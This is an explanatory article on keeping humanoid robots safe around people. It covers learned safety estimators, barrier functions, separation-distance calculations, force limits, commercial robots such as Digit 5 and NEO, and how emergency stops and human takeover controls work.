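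For the inverted pendulum in the first section, we can work out by hand that the robot can stop without taking a step only while its capture point is under its foot. More realistic models quickly become impossible to compute because they have too many states. If each variable can take 100 values, a pendulum with one position and one speed has 10,000 states. A robot with 20 joints has 20 angles and 20 speeds, which gives 10⁸⁰ states.

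*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) approximates the answer with a neural network. The method assigns each moment a danger signal, which is positive when the robot is unsafe, and trains the network to predict the highest signal from now on. If the signals from now on are −0.8, −0.5 and +0.3, the correct prediction is +0.3, which means the robot is safe now but will become unsafe.

Older methods train each prediction on the one for the next time step, so the effect of a fall spreads back only one step per update. Chen and colleagues instead look ahead by a random number of steps, 100 on average at their main setting, and use the worst signal they find. They prove that an idealised version of this method settles on a single answer, which approaches the true value as the look-ahead grows. The proof does not cover the errors of a particular trained network.

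In simulation, the network classified 0.21% of unsafe states as safe when the danger was losing balance on flat ground, and 6.12% when the danger also included collisions. When the team pushed a real G1 and threw balls at it, these miss rates rose to 20.31% and 30.54%. A network trained on the complete outcomes of the simulated runs, which Chen and colleagues treat as a best case, still missed 19.92% and 23.21%. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from moving to a real robot, whatever the training method.

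These miss rates are much higher than PRISM's 5.9% on real-robot data, but the two are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues predict what happens if the robot carries on with its current controller, whereas PRISM predicts what happens if it stops. Chen and colleagues checked their predictions against events on the real robot, but PRISM's were checked against simulator results, so its miss rate might also rise if someone tested it with real stops.

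### Barrier functions

A control barrier function does not try to map every safe state. Engineers write a formula *B* that is positive while the robot is within a safety limit and zero at the limit itself. A filter then adjusts the learned controller's commands so that *B* never falls faster than a set rate:

d*B*/d*t* ≥ −γ*B*

Suppose *B* is the distance to the top of a staircase and γ is 1 per second. The robot may approach at up to 1 m/s when it is 1 m away, but at no more than 0.2 m/s when it is 20 cm away, so it never goes over the edge. The filter changes the learned controller's commands only when they would break this limit.

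The guarantee holds only if the robot measures the distance correctly, slows down as the model predicts, and always has a command available that satisfies the rule. A robot in mid-stride may have no such command. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *SHIELD* that engineers can add a barrier function to a robot that already works, whereas changing a limit built into a network's training means retraining the network. The drawback, they say, is that a barrier function needs an accurate model of how the robot moves.

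Limits can also conflict. An arm in a cluttered cupboard may have no movement that keeps it far enough from a shelf, a glass and the robot's own chest. The *Humanoid Robots* page from Intelligent Control Lab, the group behind PRISM and λ-Reachability, describes a method that relaxes conflicting limits as little as possible. The robot then always has a command to follow, but it may come closer to something than the original limit allowed.

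Engineers can train a neural network to serve as the barrier function when they cannot write one by hand. Chen and colleagues note that training usually checks the rule only at sampled states, so without further verification the rule may not hold between those states.

### Failure detectors for learned controllers

A failure detector monitors a learned controller for signs that it is about to fail, such as unfamiliar camera images or erratic commands. It needs no equations for the robot's movement, which makes it attractive for controllers that fold laundry or pack boxes, but it usually guarantees much less than methods that use such equations.

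One common way to set the alarm level is conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past runs to limit errors on new ones. For example, a designer could record the highest alarm score in each of 99 successful runs, sort the scores from lowest to highest and set the alarm level just above the 95th. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The method does not limit the share of failures that the detector misses, and the 5% limit is no longer guaranteed if the robot moves to a different kitchen.

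Falls are easy to simulate in large numbers, which is an advantage for fall detectors. But the detector that Meng and colleagues trained responds only once a fall is unavoidable, which is too late for an ordinary stop. An earlier study, *Predicting Falls of a Humanoid Robot through Machine Learning*, identified the conflict between warning early and avoiding false alarms.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* combines two estimators, a detector that learns from the results of actual attempts to stop and another that learns from a reachability calculation. Neither depends on what the robot was doing before the stop, so the same pair works for different tasks without retraining, whereas PRISM's monitor is specific to one task and environment.

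Requiring the two estimators to agree helps most when they make different mistakes. If each wrongly approves 5% of unsafe states and their errors are independent, both approve only 0.25%. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 5%.

Other systems hand control to a person or a second controller. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, which asks a human supervisor to take over when a situation looks unusually new or risky. It sets the thresholds for asking according to how much help the supervisor can give. In a test, ten people played a memory game while supervising simulated robots that inserted pegs. Both the people and the robots did better than with the next-best methods, and the people intervened less. However, a robot that is losing its balance, unlike one inserting a peg, can't wait for a supervisor to respond.

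| Method | What it provides | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reachability | Proof that the robot can avoid failure from certain states | The model and the limits on disturbances are right, and the model is small enough to compute |
| Barrier function | Proof that the robot stays within a stated limit | The model and sensors are accurate, and a suitable command always exists |
| λ-Reachability | An estimate of whether the robot will become unsafe if it carries on | The real robot behaves like the simulated one |
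| PRISM | An estimate of whether one particular fallback would succeed | The task, fallback and floor match the training, and the simulator judges stops correctly |
| Failure detector with conformal prediction | A limit on false alarms | New runs take place under the same conditions as the earlier ones |

*Rethinking Robot Safety*, a Carnegie Mellon thesis that includes the work on λ-Reachability, treats errors in learned safety estimates as inevitable. Designers can still use the estimates. In a warehouse, barrier functions could limit a few easily measured quantities, such as walking speed near a loading dock. A learned monitor could also delay risky movements while people are nearby, as an extra precaution that does not count towards the robot's SIL.

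The designer of a home robot doesn't know the floor or the tasks in advance, so a monitor like PRISM's would often face conditions it wasn't trained on. It would be safer to limit the robot to slow movements from which it can almost always stop, even if chores then take much longer.

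## Stopping before the robot reaches a person

A robot that moves slowly needs less room to stop when somebody approaches. Factories use this in speed and separation monitoring. The safety system measures the distance to the nearest person, slows the robot as that distance shrinks, and stops it before contact. ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), its 2025 edition puts the distance formula in a binding annex and ties the method more closely to functional safety requirements. The sensor that detects people is therefore part of a safety function, and failing to detect someone is as serious as a stop button that fails.

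### The separation distance

*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* sets out the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a space with people:

*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*ₕ + *Z*ᵣ

*S*ₚ is the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time. Suppose the example robot is walking at 1 m/s towards a person who approaches at 1.6 m/s. Its safety system takes 0.2 s to react, and the robot then takes 1.0 s to stop.

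| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*ₕ | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.2 + 1.0) | 1.92 m |
| *S*ᵣ | The robot's movement before it begins to stop | 1 × 0.2 | 0.20 m |
| *S*ₛ | The robot's movement while stopping | ½ × 1 × 1.0 | 0.50 m |
| *C* | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | Depends on the sensor | Margin |
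| *Z*ₕ and *Z*ᵣ | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | Depend on the sensors | Margin |

The first three terms add up to 2.62 m, which would be enough for a machine that cannot fall over. But if the example robot falls at the end of the stop, it can hit anything within 1.7 m, its own height. This increases the distance to about 4.3 m, before any margins.

A small fixed arm needs far less separation distance. The sample values in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) are 0.3 m/s for the arm, 0.8 m/s for the person and 0.15 s for the stop. They give a distance of about 0.35 m, including 0.12 m of margins.

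Every extra tenth of a second that the example robot takes to stop adds 21 cm to the distance required, mostly because the person keeps walking. Ding and colleagues had to account for this delay when they placed a light curtain across the open side of a humanoid's work area. The humanoid's stopping time depended on its balance controller and on where it was in its stride, so they used the longest time measured. They also had to limit the robot's speed and route, because it might be walking towards the curtain. They describe the result as a worst-case bound, not a certified distance.

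If the example robot's stopping time varied as much as the G1's, from 0.5 to 1.3 s, its separation distance would range from 3.3 m to almost 5 m. The robot would always have to keep the longer distance unless its safety system could reliably detect which part of the stride it was in.

The distance needed can also grow as the robot ages or the floor changes. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives a worked example of a robot that needs 1.90 m at first. Weaker braking, a reaction 60 ms slower and another 0.10 m of sensing uncertainty raise this to about 2.86 m. The weaker braking accounts for 0.70 m of the increase. If the robot still keeps a gap of 2.0 m, it is 0.86 m too close.

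Even a distance of 4.3 m does not protect someone who keeps walking toward the robot after it has stopped, because a standing humanoid can still fall. A fall takes 1.1 s, and in that time the person walks another 1.8 m, into the robot's path.

Sitting down mostly removes this danger, but it takes time. If the example robot needs three seconds to sit after it stops walking, the person will have covered 6.7 m and the robot 0.7 m by the time it is seated. The robot would therefore have to detect the person from about 7.4 m away to sit down in time.

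### A factory aisle and a kitchen

The next table compares the example robot with a slower version of itself and with a wheeled base that brakes as hard as it can without tipping.

| Robot | Person's movement | Robot's movement | Possible fall | Total before margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking at 1 m/s, stopping in 1.0 s | 1.92 m | 0.70 m | 1.7 m | 4.3 m |
| Walking at 0.3 m/s, stopping in 0.3 s | 0.80 m | 0.11 m | 1.7 m | 2.6 m |
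| Wheeled base at 1 m/s, stopping in 0.37 s | 0.91 m | 0.39 m | None | 1.3 m |

In a warehouse aisle 3 m wide, the walking robot has to stop for anyone within 4.3 m in either direction. The aisle is narrower than that distance, so the robot cannot pass a worker even on the opposite side. If somebody spends five minutes picking items from a shelf, the robot has to wait or take another route. A manager can reduce these delays by giving people and robots different aisles or different hours.

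The robot can also slow down early so that it seldom has to stop. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for a robot arm, in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm stops when someone enters the inner field. In the warning field, its speed increases linearly with the person's distance, from zero at the inner boundary to normal at the outer one. With boundaries at 4.3 m and 6.3 m, the arm would run at half speed when a person is 5.3 m away. The system also tracks where people walk and proposes new field sizes to match.

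Fixed fields waste space when the robot is already moving slowly. The robot in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) has a spherical stop zone around each of its links, and the zones grow as the robot speeds up and shrink as it slows down. Safety interventions made production take 11% longer. The system recalculates the zones every 0.1 s, so at the example robot's closing speed of 2.6 m/s, the gap to a person shrinks by 26 cm between updates.

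A 3 m by 4 m kitchen is 5 m from corner to corner, so a robot in the middle is never more than 2.5 m from anyone in the room. Even at 0.3 m/s, it would therefore have to stop whenever somebody came in. If the door is 2 m away, the person is already too close when the robot first detects them. A robot walking at full speed would need about 6 m of separation from a child running at 3 m/s.

A walking robot that followed this rule could do chores only in empty rooms. The wheeled base needs 1.3 m, so it could load a dishwasher at one end of the kitchen while someone cooked at the other.

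### Why force limits do not solve the problem

Many factory arms work much closer to people because the rules allow them to touch someone gently. This method, called power and force limiting, caps the energy that a collision can transfer. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how the energy cap becomes a speed limit. If the body behaves like a spring, the limit is:

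*v* = *F* × √[(1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ) / *k*]

*F* is the highest force permitted on that part of the body, and *k* is the body part's stiffness. The effective masses *m*ᵣ and *m*ₕ are how much of the robot's and the person's mass takes part in the collision.

If the limit for a brief blow to the chest is 280 newtons, and the chest has a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kg, an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg could move at up to 0.93 m/s. If the example robot walks into someone and its full 66 kg counts as effective mass, the speed limit falls to 0.35 m/s, about a third of its walking speed.

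A fall releases around 520 J, far more than the 1.6 J or so that can go into the chest under the figures above. Only part of that energy would reach the person, but less than 1% of it is enough to exceed the limit. Even when the robot is still, its weight presses down with about 650 newtons. A designer can limit the force of a fixed arm by capping its motor torque, because the base carries the arm's weight, but no torque setting reduces the weight of a robot lying on top of somebody.

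Contact can also cause the fall. A robot arm bolted to the floor can go limp or back away when it touches someone, but a walking robot that does the same shifts its centre of mass and may need to take a step to keep its balance, which could land on the person's foot.

Contact forces are also harder to test on a robot that can fall. ISO 10218 includes guidance on measuring them with spring-loaded instruments in worst-case situations. A tester can list the places where an arm might trap or strike someone, but a falling robot can land on its shoulder, knee or battery pack, from any direction, and the person underneath may be a toddler rather than an adult worker. Force limits are still useful for a humanoid's hands when it is seated or firmly supported, for example while it passes someone a cup.

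### Digit 5

Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026. The company's aim for the robot is "cooperative safety", which it defines as operating in the same space as people at a safe distance without relying on barriers. The definition does not include touching people or handing them things.

Digit 5 is 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg, nearly twice as much as the example robot, according to Фокин (2026), in *Андроид Agility Robotics присел при опасном сближении с людьми*. If its centre of mass is at the same fraction of its height as the example robot's, it stores about 1,200 J when standing.

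The robot detects people with vision-based sensors and AI software running on an onboard NVIDIA computer, the IGX Thor (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). It can respond by avoiding the person, stopping, or "assuming a seated position", according to Agility's announcement (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*). Lights and sounds also warn people before the robot moves. An independent safety controller backs up the AI (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Launches Digit 5*).

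Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told Ars Technica that the robot's response depends on the kind of human presence it detects. In Agility's promotional video, Digit 5 moves out of the way of someone walking towards it, stands still while someone passes, and drops down when a person comes round a corner. The robot has time to change route when a person is far away, but someone coming round a corner may already be close enough for it to fall on them. Dropping down reduces the reach and energy of a fall.

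But neither Pearl nor Tangermann gives the distance at which each response begins or the time Digit 5 takes to sit. A buyer would need both figures, measured with a full load, to work out whether the robot can finish sitting before a worker reaches it. The video shows that the robot can make the movement, but it doesn't show how often the movement succeeds.

In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive had earlier explained cooperative safety with the example of a robot encountering a person in an aisle. The robot must first recognise that it is facing a human and "not a stone pillar", then power off parts of itself. Cutting power to the arms would be sensible because it prevents them from striking the person without taking away the robot's support.

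Barriers take up a lot of floor space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said a warehouse could not surround each of 150 robots with a "10-by-20" set of plexiglass walls, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). If Diez meant feet, each enclosure covers about 19 m². If Digit 5 had the example robot's speeds and stopping time, it would need 4.4 m of separation, and a circle of that radius covers about 61 m². The circle moves with the robot and matters only when someone enters it, so Digit 5 should save space in a quiet warehouse. In a crowded one, people might enter the circle so often that the robot spends much of the day sitting down.

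Agility has not yet shown that independent certifiers accept Digit 5's human detection. Before Digit 5 appeared, when the chipmaker NVIDIA launched its robot safety platform, NVIDIA's inspection lab was examining Digit's safety software and AI for Agility ahead of final third-party certification. Coverage of Digit 5's launch mentions no certificate for it. An earlier Digit passed a field inspection in November 2025, but it worked behind barriers. Фокин reports that the first customers will get access in the first half of 2027, and Koetsier expects wider availability late that year.

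### May a neural network trigger the stop?

A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is in its beam without having to recognise it, and engineers can calculate how often its electronics will fail. However, it cannot distinguish a pallet from a person, so a robot in a crowded warehouse would stop constantly. It also works poorly on a robot that leans. If a scanner sits 0.3 m above the floor and the robot tilts forward by 5 degrees, the beam hits the floor 3.4 m ahead, short of the 4.3 m the robot needs.

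Cameras and a neural network can cover a person's whole height and distinguish people from pallets, but people disagree about whether a robot should be allowed to depend on them. There is little objection to a learned detector that only adds stops to those of a simpler sensor, because if it misses a person, the robot is no more dangerous than it would be without the detector. Digit 5 has no barriers around it, so someone could be injured if its detector misses them.

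Extra stops also give a walking robot more chances to fall. If its fallback controller succeeds 99.9% of the time, ten false alarms an hour over 2,000 hours a year would cause 20 falls.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification still in preparation, is meant to open the way for AI in safety functions, which the current IEC 61508 rules out. Agility, which is contributing to the work, wants it to address two principles. The first is that developers should measure how well a model performs, including whether the system detects the model's failures, and then state the model's limitations and the remaining risk. The second is that they should keep monitoring deployed robots for poor performance, unforeseen conditions and drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change.

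This is a better approach than banning learned detectors or accepting a single accuracy score. But Agility sells a robot that depends on a learned detector, and NVIDIA, which sells the computer, says it leads the work on both IEC 61508 and TS 22440. Both companies have engineers who know the subject well, and both would benefit from rules their products can meet.

To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a detector used as a safety function meets the PL d limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, a company would need about three million hours of testing without a dangerous miss. Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours by September 2026. Even if the new detector had been running for all of those hours and had never missed anyone, its true rate of dangerous failures could still be 46 times the limit.

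A fleet of 1,500 robots working 2,000 hours each could accumulate three million hours in a year. The company could start counting hours while the robots are still behind barriers, by running the detector without relying on it and checking its results against other sensors. The hours would count only if people regularly came close enough to test the detector. A retrained network can make new mistakes, so a major update might restart the count.

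A detector's speed matters as well as its accuracy. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that the separation distance has to include the software's worst-case running time and the effects of hardware faults. If a detector usually responds in 50 ms but occasionally takes 300 ms, the robot must allow for 300 ms. At 2.6 m/s, the extra 250 ms adds 65 cm to the separation distance.

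### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics platform addresses some of these problems by checking the detector from outside. Its IGX Thor computer contains a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clock and connections, isolated from the part that runs the neural networks. NVIDIA rates the island as capable of SIL 3, which means the hardware is suitable for building a function at that level. The rating does not cover how reliably a neural network running next to it recognises people.

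One part of Halos uses cameras around the building, which can see past corners that block the robot's own view. NVIDIA's example is an autonomous forklift loading a trailer. The forklift's onboard sensors mistake the trailer walls and cargo for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. In the Halos design, cameras watch the loading area, and a neural network tracks people and vehicles. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the area is empty, a simple program on the safety island switches off the forklift's onboard protection. It switches the protection back on as soon as a worker enters.

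A separate monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those the network trained on. If the lights fail or steam covers a lens, the monitor raises an alert and the forklift goes back to its onboard sensors. This is a good fallback for a forklift, because it still has those sensors and is safe when stationary.

Turning off the onboard protection removes a second sensor that might detect a worker the cameras miss, so NVIDIA goes too far in concluding that safety and productivity "are no longer in tension". The design also discards reports that arrive too late. A late report that someone has entered should count as a fault and restore the onboard protection, because otherwise the forklift would carry on as if the area were empty.

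TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, has inspected the trailer example as a safety concept. It is also inspecting IGX Thor and the Halos software for certification readiness, according to NVIDIA. The core software is in early access. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility has also partnered with FORT Robotics for Digit 5, which will extend the robot's awareness beyond its own sensors.

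### People unlike the training data

A detector trained mostly on upright adults in warehouses may not recognise a child crawling under a table, someone lying on the floor after a fall, or a person carrying a large box that covers their head and chest. An average error rate can hide these failures. If 100 of 100,000 test images show crawling children, a detector that misses every one can still be right on 99.9% of the images.

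Checking many images a second does not necessarily help. If the detector misses the child in one image because of an unfamiliar posture, it will probably miss the child in all the following images too.

A monitor for unusual images may also miss a child under a table, because the child changes only a small part of an otherwise familiar kitchen, whereas dim lights or steam change the whole picture. Developers therefore need separate error rates for children, wheelchair users, people lying down and people who are partly hidden, with enough tests of each group to reveal rare misses.

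Monitoring after deployment has a similar limitation, because a robot keeps no record of a person it never detected. But it can record how far away each person was when first detected. If the robot repeatedly first detects people in one doorway from 1.5 m away, it is detecting them too late, and engineers can investigate before anyone is hurt. A warehouse operator can review such cases with the staff, but a family may not want a company to examine recordings of their children, even when doing so would improve the detector.

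A home robot would be safer if it did not depend on recognising people. It could stop for anything that moves or was not there before, using depth sensors to measure the distance. A learned detector could then make the robot more cautious, never less. The robot would often stop for cats and laundry, but it would also stop for a child hidden under a blanket.

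## Giving people the means to stop the robot

A robot's detector can miss a child, and detecting people doesn't prevent other dangers, such as the robot putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove. In both cases, someone nearby has to stop the robot. They need a control they can reach in time, and the robot must not fall on them when they use it.

An emergency stop must work at all times and override everything else, but controls that don't meet these requirements are still useful for everyday pauses. According to SoftBank Robotics' *How do I stop the machine in an emergency*, users of a cleaning robot should pause it with the start/stop button and save the emergency button for emergencies. Fourier's *After Operation Completion* makes a similar distinction for a humanoid, whose remote has a "Stand" button that pauses the robot on its feet. Fourier also recommends using the emergency stop when the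 robot is about to fall. If that button removes the motors' torque, pressing it makes the fall certain, though it may reduce damage to the joints.

### Comparing the controls

The times below are rough estimates of how long a person needs to use each control. They leave out the time needed to notice the danger.

| Control | Who can reach it | Time to use it | How it fails | Emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
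| Button on the robot's body | Anyone within arm's length | 1 s if close, longer if the robot is moving away | The person can't catch the robot or get past its arms | Yes |
| Button on the wall | Anyone who can walk to it | 2 to 5 s | Furniture blocks it, or its radio link drops | Yes, if a lost link stops the robot |
| Pendant (a handheld unit that also drives the robot) | The trained person holding it | Under 1 s | Someone puts it down, or its battery runs out | Yes, if it has a dedicated stop button and a lost link stops the robot |
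| Wireless stop (a single button, worn or carried) | Whoever has it | 1 to 2 s | It is out of range or in a drawer | Yes, if a lost link stops the robot |
| Phone app | The owner | 5 to 15 s | Locked screen, flat battery, no network | No |
| Spoken command | Anyone within the robot's hearing | 1 to 2 s | Noise, a weak voice, a misheard word | No |
| Remote operator | One person, perhaps in another city | About 1 s if they are watching | Blind spots, lost link | No, only an extra safeguard |
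| Fleet-wide stop | A site supervisor | Several seconds | Lost network; it also stops robots that were doing no harm | Only in addition to a stop on each robot |

Some robots come with more than one way to stop them. Rainbow Robotics' *E‑Stop Basics* describes a stop button and a remote stop for the company's wheeled RB-Y1, both of which cut the power.

A wall button for a mobile robot needs a radio link, so it shares the weaknesses of a wireless stop. Unitree's *Go1 User Manual* (2021), for a four-legged robot, limits the wireless emergency brake to 10 m with no obstruction or interference. In most homes, that condition no longer holds once the robot enters the next room.

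A designer can make the robot stop whenever it loses the signal from a wireless stop button. The University of Hertfordshire's *Releasing the emergency stop*, a guide to a research robot in a house, lists a disconnected wireless stop among the events that halt the robot. This is the right choice for an emergency stop. But if the robot halts every time someone carries the button into the garden, the family may start leaving the button on a shelf beside the robot instead of wearing it.

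A spoken stop command needs no hands or device, so it is valuable to someone lying under the robot. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) reports that 1X's humanoid recognises when someone is addressing it and responds only when appropriate. That suits conversation, but the robot may not recognise that a visitor shouting "stop!" from the hallway is addressing it. The command should work whoever says it. A few false stops caused by the television are acceptable if the robot stops gently.

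Two controls on the same robot can also do different things. The rear stop button on Rainbow Robotics' four-legged RBQ puts every joint into "High Damping", and the robot may settle to the ground. The app's Emergency button instead cuts power to all the motors, according to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures*. The legs do not lock, so the robot can slide or roll on a slope or stairs. Someone who has practised with only one of these controls may not expect what the other does.

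### A button on a moving robot's back

A button on the robot's back keeps the user away from its hands and is hard for the robot to press by accident, but the user has to get behind a moving machine. Suppose the example robot is walking away at 1 m/s and a worker 2 m behind it follows at 1.6 m/s. The worker gains on the robot at 0.6 m/s and, with a reach of 0.6 m, has to close a gap of 1.4 m. This takes about 2.3 s, and an older person who walks at 0.8 m/s would not catch up.

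If the robot is walking towards the user, they have to step aside, let it pass and reach for its back while within the 1.7 m where it could fall on them. Someone it has pinned against a counter is probably facing its chest. A hard slap between the shoulders can also push the robot forward just as it tries to balance.

UBTECH's instructions for one of its humanoids require people to stay out of range of its arms and legs while it moves. If the robot goes out of control, the user should press the "C" button on the remote, which stiffens all the joints. If that does not work in time, the user should press the emergency stop on the robot's back, which means entering the area they were supposed to avoid.

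The research robot Care-O-bot 4 has stop buttons on the front and rear of its torso, plus a wireless stop, according to *Care-O-bot 4 Safety*. A home robot should have at least as many stop controls, including a button low enough for someone on the floor to reach. Buttons on the body work well when a robot is standing still but offer poor protection when it is walking.

### From noticing danger to standstill

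Suppose the example robot is walking at 1 m/s towards something it should not touch. The table compares a trained worker holding a pendant with an older person alone at home. The human times are assumptions, and real people vary a great deal.

| Step | Worker with a pendant | Older person wearing a wireless stop | Older person with a phone app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realises something is wrong | 0.4 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
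| Decides to stop the robot | 0.3 s | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Finds and presses the control | 0.5 s | 1.5 s | 10 s |
| Signal reaches the robot | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot steps to a stable stance | 1.1 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| **Total time** | **2.4 s** | **6.2 s** | **15.1 s** |
| **Distance the robot travels** | **1.9 m** | **5.7 m** | **14.6 m** |

The worker's actions take up half of the total time needed to stop the robot, and the app user's take up almost 90%. With the app, the robot could cross the whole kitchen before it stopped. Even with the wearable button, it travels farther than the kitchen's 5 m from corner to corner.

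Slowing the robot down helps the older person more than a faster button would. At 0.3 m/s, the robot travels about 1.6 m before stopping if the person uses the wearable button, and about 4.2 m if they use the app.

The robot's full response to an emergency stop can also take longer than the signal delay. Standard Bots' *Safety* gives worst-case times for the Thor industrial arm of 50 ms to detect the stop and 600 ms for the full response.

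A handheld control cannot prevent a fall that has already begun, because the worker's signal arrives 1.3 s after the first sign of danger and the example robot reaches the floor in about 1.1 s.

### What home humanoids provide in 2026

1X's NEO, due in its first American homes at the end of the year, weighs 30 kg and has a soft body. If its centre of mass is proportionally as high as the example robot's, it stores about 260 J of potential energy when standing, less than half as much as the example robot. Merritt (2026) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that NEO sometimes falls.

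1X's page *NEO Home Robot* lists control by voice, app and remote pilot, along with covered joints that cannot pinch fingers. The page's features and safety specifications do not include an emergency stop, and neither the launch announcement nor 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) describes one. NEO may well have one, but a buyer could read all three documents and pay the $200 deposit without learning how to stop the robot in an emergency.

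BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that owners can end NEO's scheduled tasks at any time in the app, which is the nearest thing to a stop control. The article does not give the time NEO takes to stop or explain what it does with an object it is carrying, so this feature counts only as a convenience.

1X also tries to keep NEO out of situations that would need a stop. The robot can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things, the company's chief executive said in Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Owners can set "no go" zones, according to Oitzman's *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (2025).

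Unitree's humanoids have documented emergency stops, but users trigger them with button combinations on a handheld controller. According to the *Unitree R1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, Unitree's German distributor, holding L2 and B for more than five seconds puts the robot into a damping mode, and it gradually lowers itself to the ground. The long hold presumably prevents accidental stops, but the example robot would walk 5 m in that time.

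On the larger G1, the button combination depends on the software version. MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree G1 User Manual* lists it as L2 and B on the current version but L1 and A on an older one. Someone who mixes up the two in a panic may trigger a different command. On the current version, L2 and A makes the robot squat, and on the older one, L1 and B removes all torque from the joints, so a standing robot would collapse.

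According to the G1 manual, the robot slowly falls to the ground after an emergency stop. The manual also warns operators against using the same damping mode to shut down a standing G1, because the robot will lose its balance. It is safer to plan for a loss of balance than for a slow fall.

Someone has to hold an R1 by a handle behind its shoulders every time it starts up, because it cannot balance while getting up. An older person may not be strong enough to support the 29 kg robot, so an emergency stop could leave it on the floor until a visitor arrives. Anyone who knows this may hesitate to press the buttons.

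Boston Dynamics avoids most of these problems by keeping its four-legged robot, Spot, out of homes. The company's *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) state that Spot is not intended for use in homes or near children, except as its documentation allows.

### Remote operators and lost connections

Owners can schedule a 1X employee to operate NEO for chores it has not learned. BGR reports that the employee works from the company's California headquarters, seeing and hearing through the robot, and that NEO's ears light up blue when an operator has permission to take over. Owners can also control NEO from anywhere with the app and a virtual-reality headset. A person in the room may therefore be dealing with a robot that someone else is controlling.

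Remote operators are a weak safeguard against sudden danger. If the video takes 0.3 s to arrive, the operator takes 0.7 s to react and the command takes 0.1 s to reach the robot, a robot walking at 1 m/s travels 1.1 m before it begins to stop. The operator may also be unable to see a toddler behind the robot. Operators are more useful after an incident, for example to call for help.

The connection can also fail mid-movement. NEO has Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G, so 5G could in principle take over if the home network fails. 1X's product page does not state whether it does, or how NEO behaves with no connection. The operating instructions for the R1 and G1 do not cover losing the signal mid-walk either. A light on the G1's remote shows when it is connected, but the user has to be looking at the light to notice a lost connection.

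Clearpath Robotics is more open about its navigation software for outdoor vehicles, which keeps a vehicle driving if the Wi-Fi drops. The stop command on the web page may then be unavailable until the connection returns. Continuing to drive is reasonable on a long outdoor route if the vehicle has a separate emergency stop. A home humanoid that loses its remote operator should instead step into a stable stance, keep hold of anything it is carrying and alert the people in the room.

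### Stopping, correcting and taking over

People often interrupt a robot because they want it to do something different, such as pick up the other cup. This correction works only if the robot interprets it correctly. If someone says "not there" and the speech software gets the words wrong, the robot may put a hot pan somewhere worse. A stop should not depend on the robot working out what the person means. Because even "stop" can mean stop talking, stop folding or stop moving, the robot should halt all three and then ask which one the person meant.

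During a takeover, a person chooses where the humanoid goes while its own controller keeps it upright, because nobody can balance a humanoid with a joystick. The R1 manual warns that low-level commands, which move individual joints, bypass the built-in balancing safeguards. A takeover control for the home should therefore exclude these commands.

The control should also stop the robot when the person lets go. Robot lawnmowers already work this way. According to Roborock's *Z1/X1* (2026), the software sends a stop command 8 ms after the user's finger leaves the remote control, because safety regulations require the cutting disc to stop within two seconds. The page answers a question about why the disc stops so often, so even a justified stop can annoy people. A walking robot should step into a stable stance when the person lets go.

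### Who may stop the robot, and who may restart it

Anyone should be able to stop the robot, including visitors, children and people it does not recognise. A child who presses the button for fun only interrupts the robot for a few minutes if it stops in a safe posture, but could be injured if it collapses. The robot should not ignore a child's press or ask for confirmation, because the child may be the one in danger. Restarting the robot can require an adult's code.

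A malicious person can disable a care robot by pressing its stop button, and designers cannot prevent this without also blocking genuine presses. Designers can, however, make the stop harmless and have the robot alert a carer. Remote stops need stricter control, with only authorised devices able to send them, because one person could stop a great many robots at once. If fallback controllers prevent a fall 99.9% of the time, stopping 1,000 walking robots together would make about one of them fall.

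In a factory, a robot can lose permission to continue even when nothing is wrong. For example, a manager might close an aisle to robots while one is carrying a tote through it. Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard, since a safe action can still be unauthorised. The robot could take the tote to an agreed drop-off point instead of making an emergency stop. Gill-Lakhowal recommends recording who approved this alternative and how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors.

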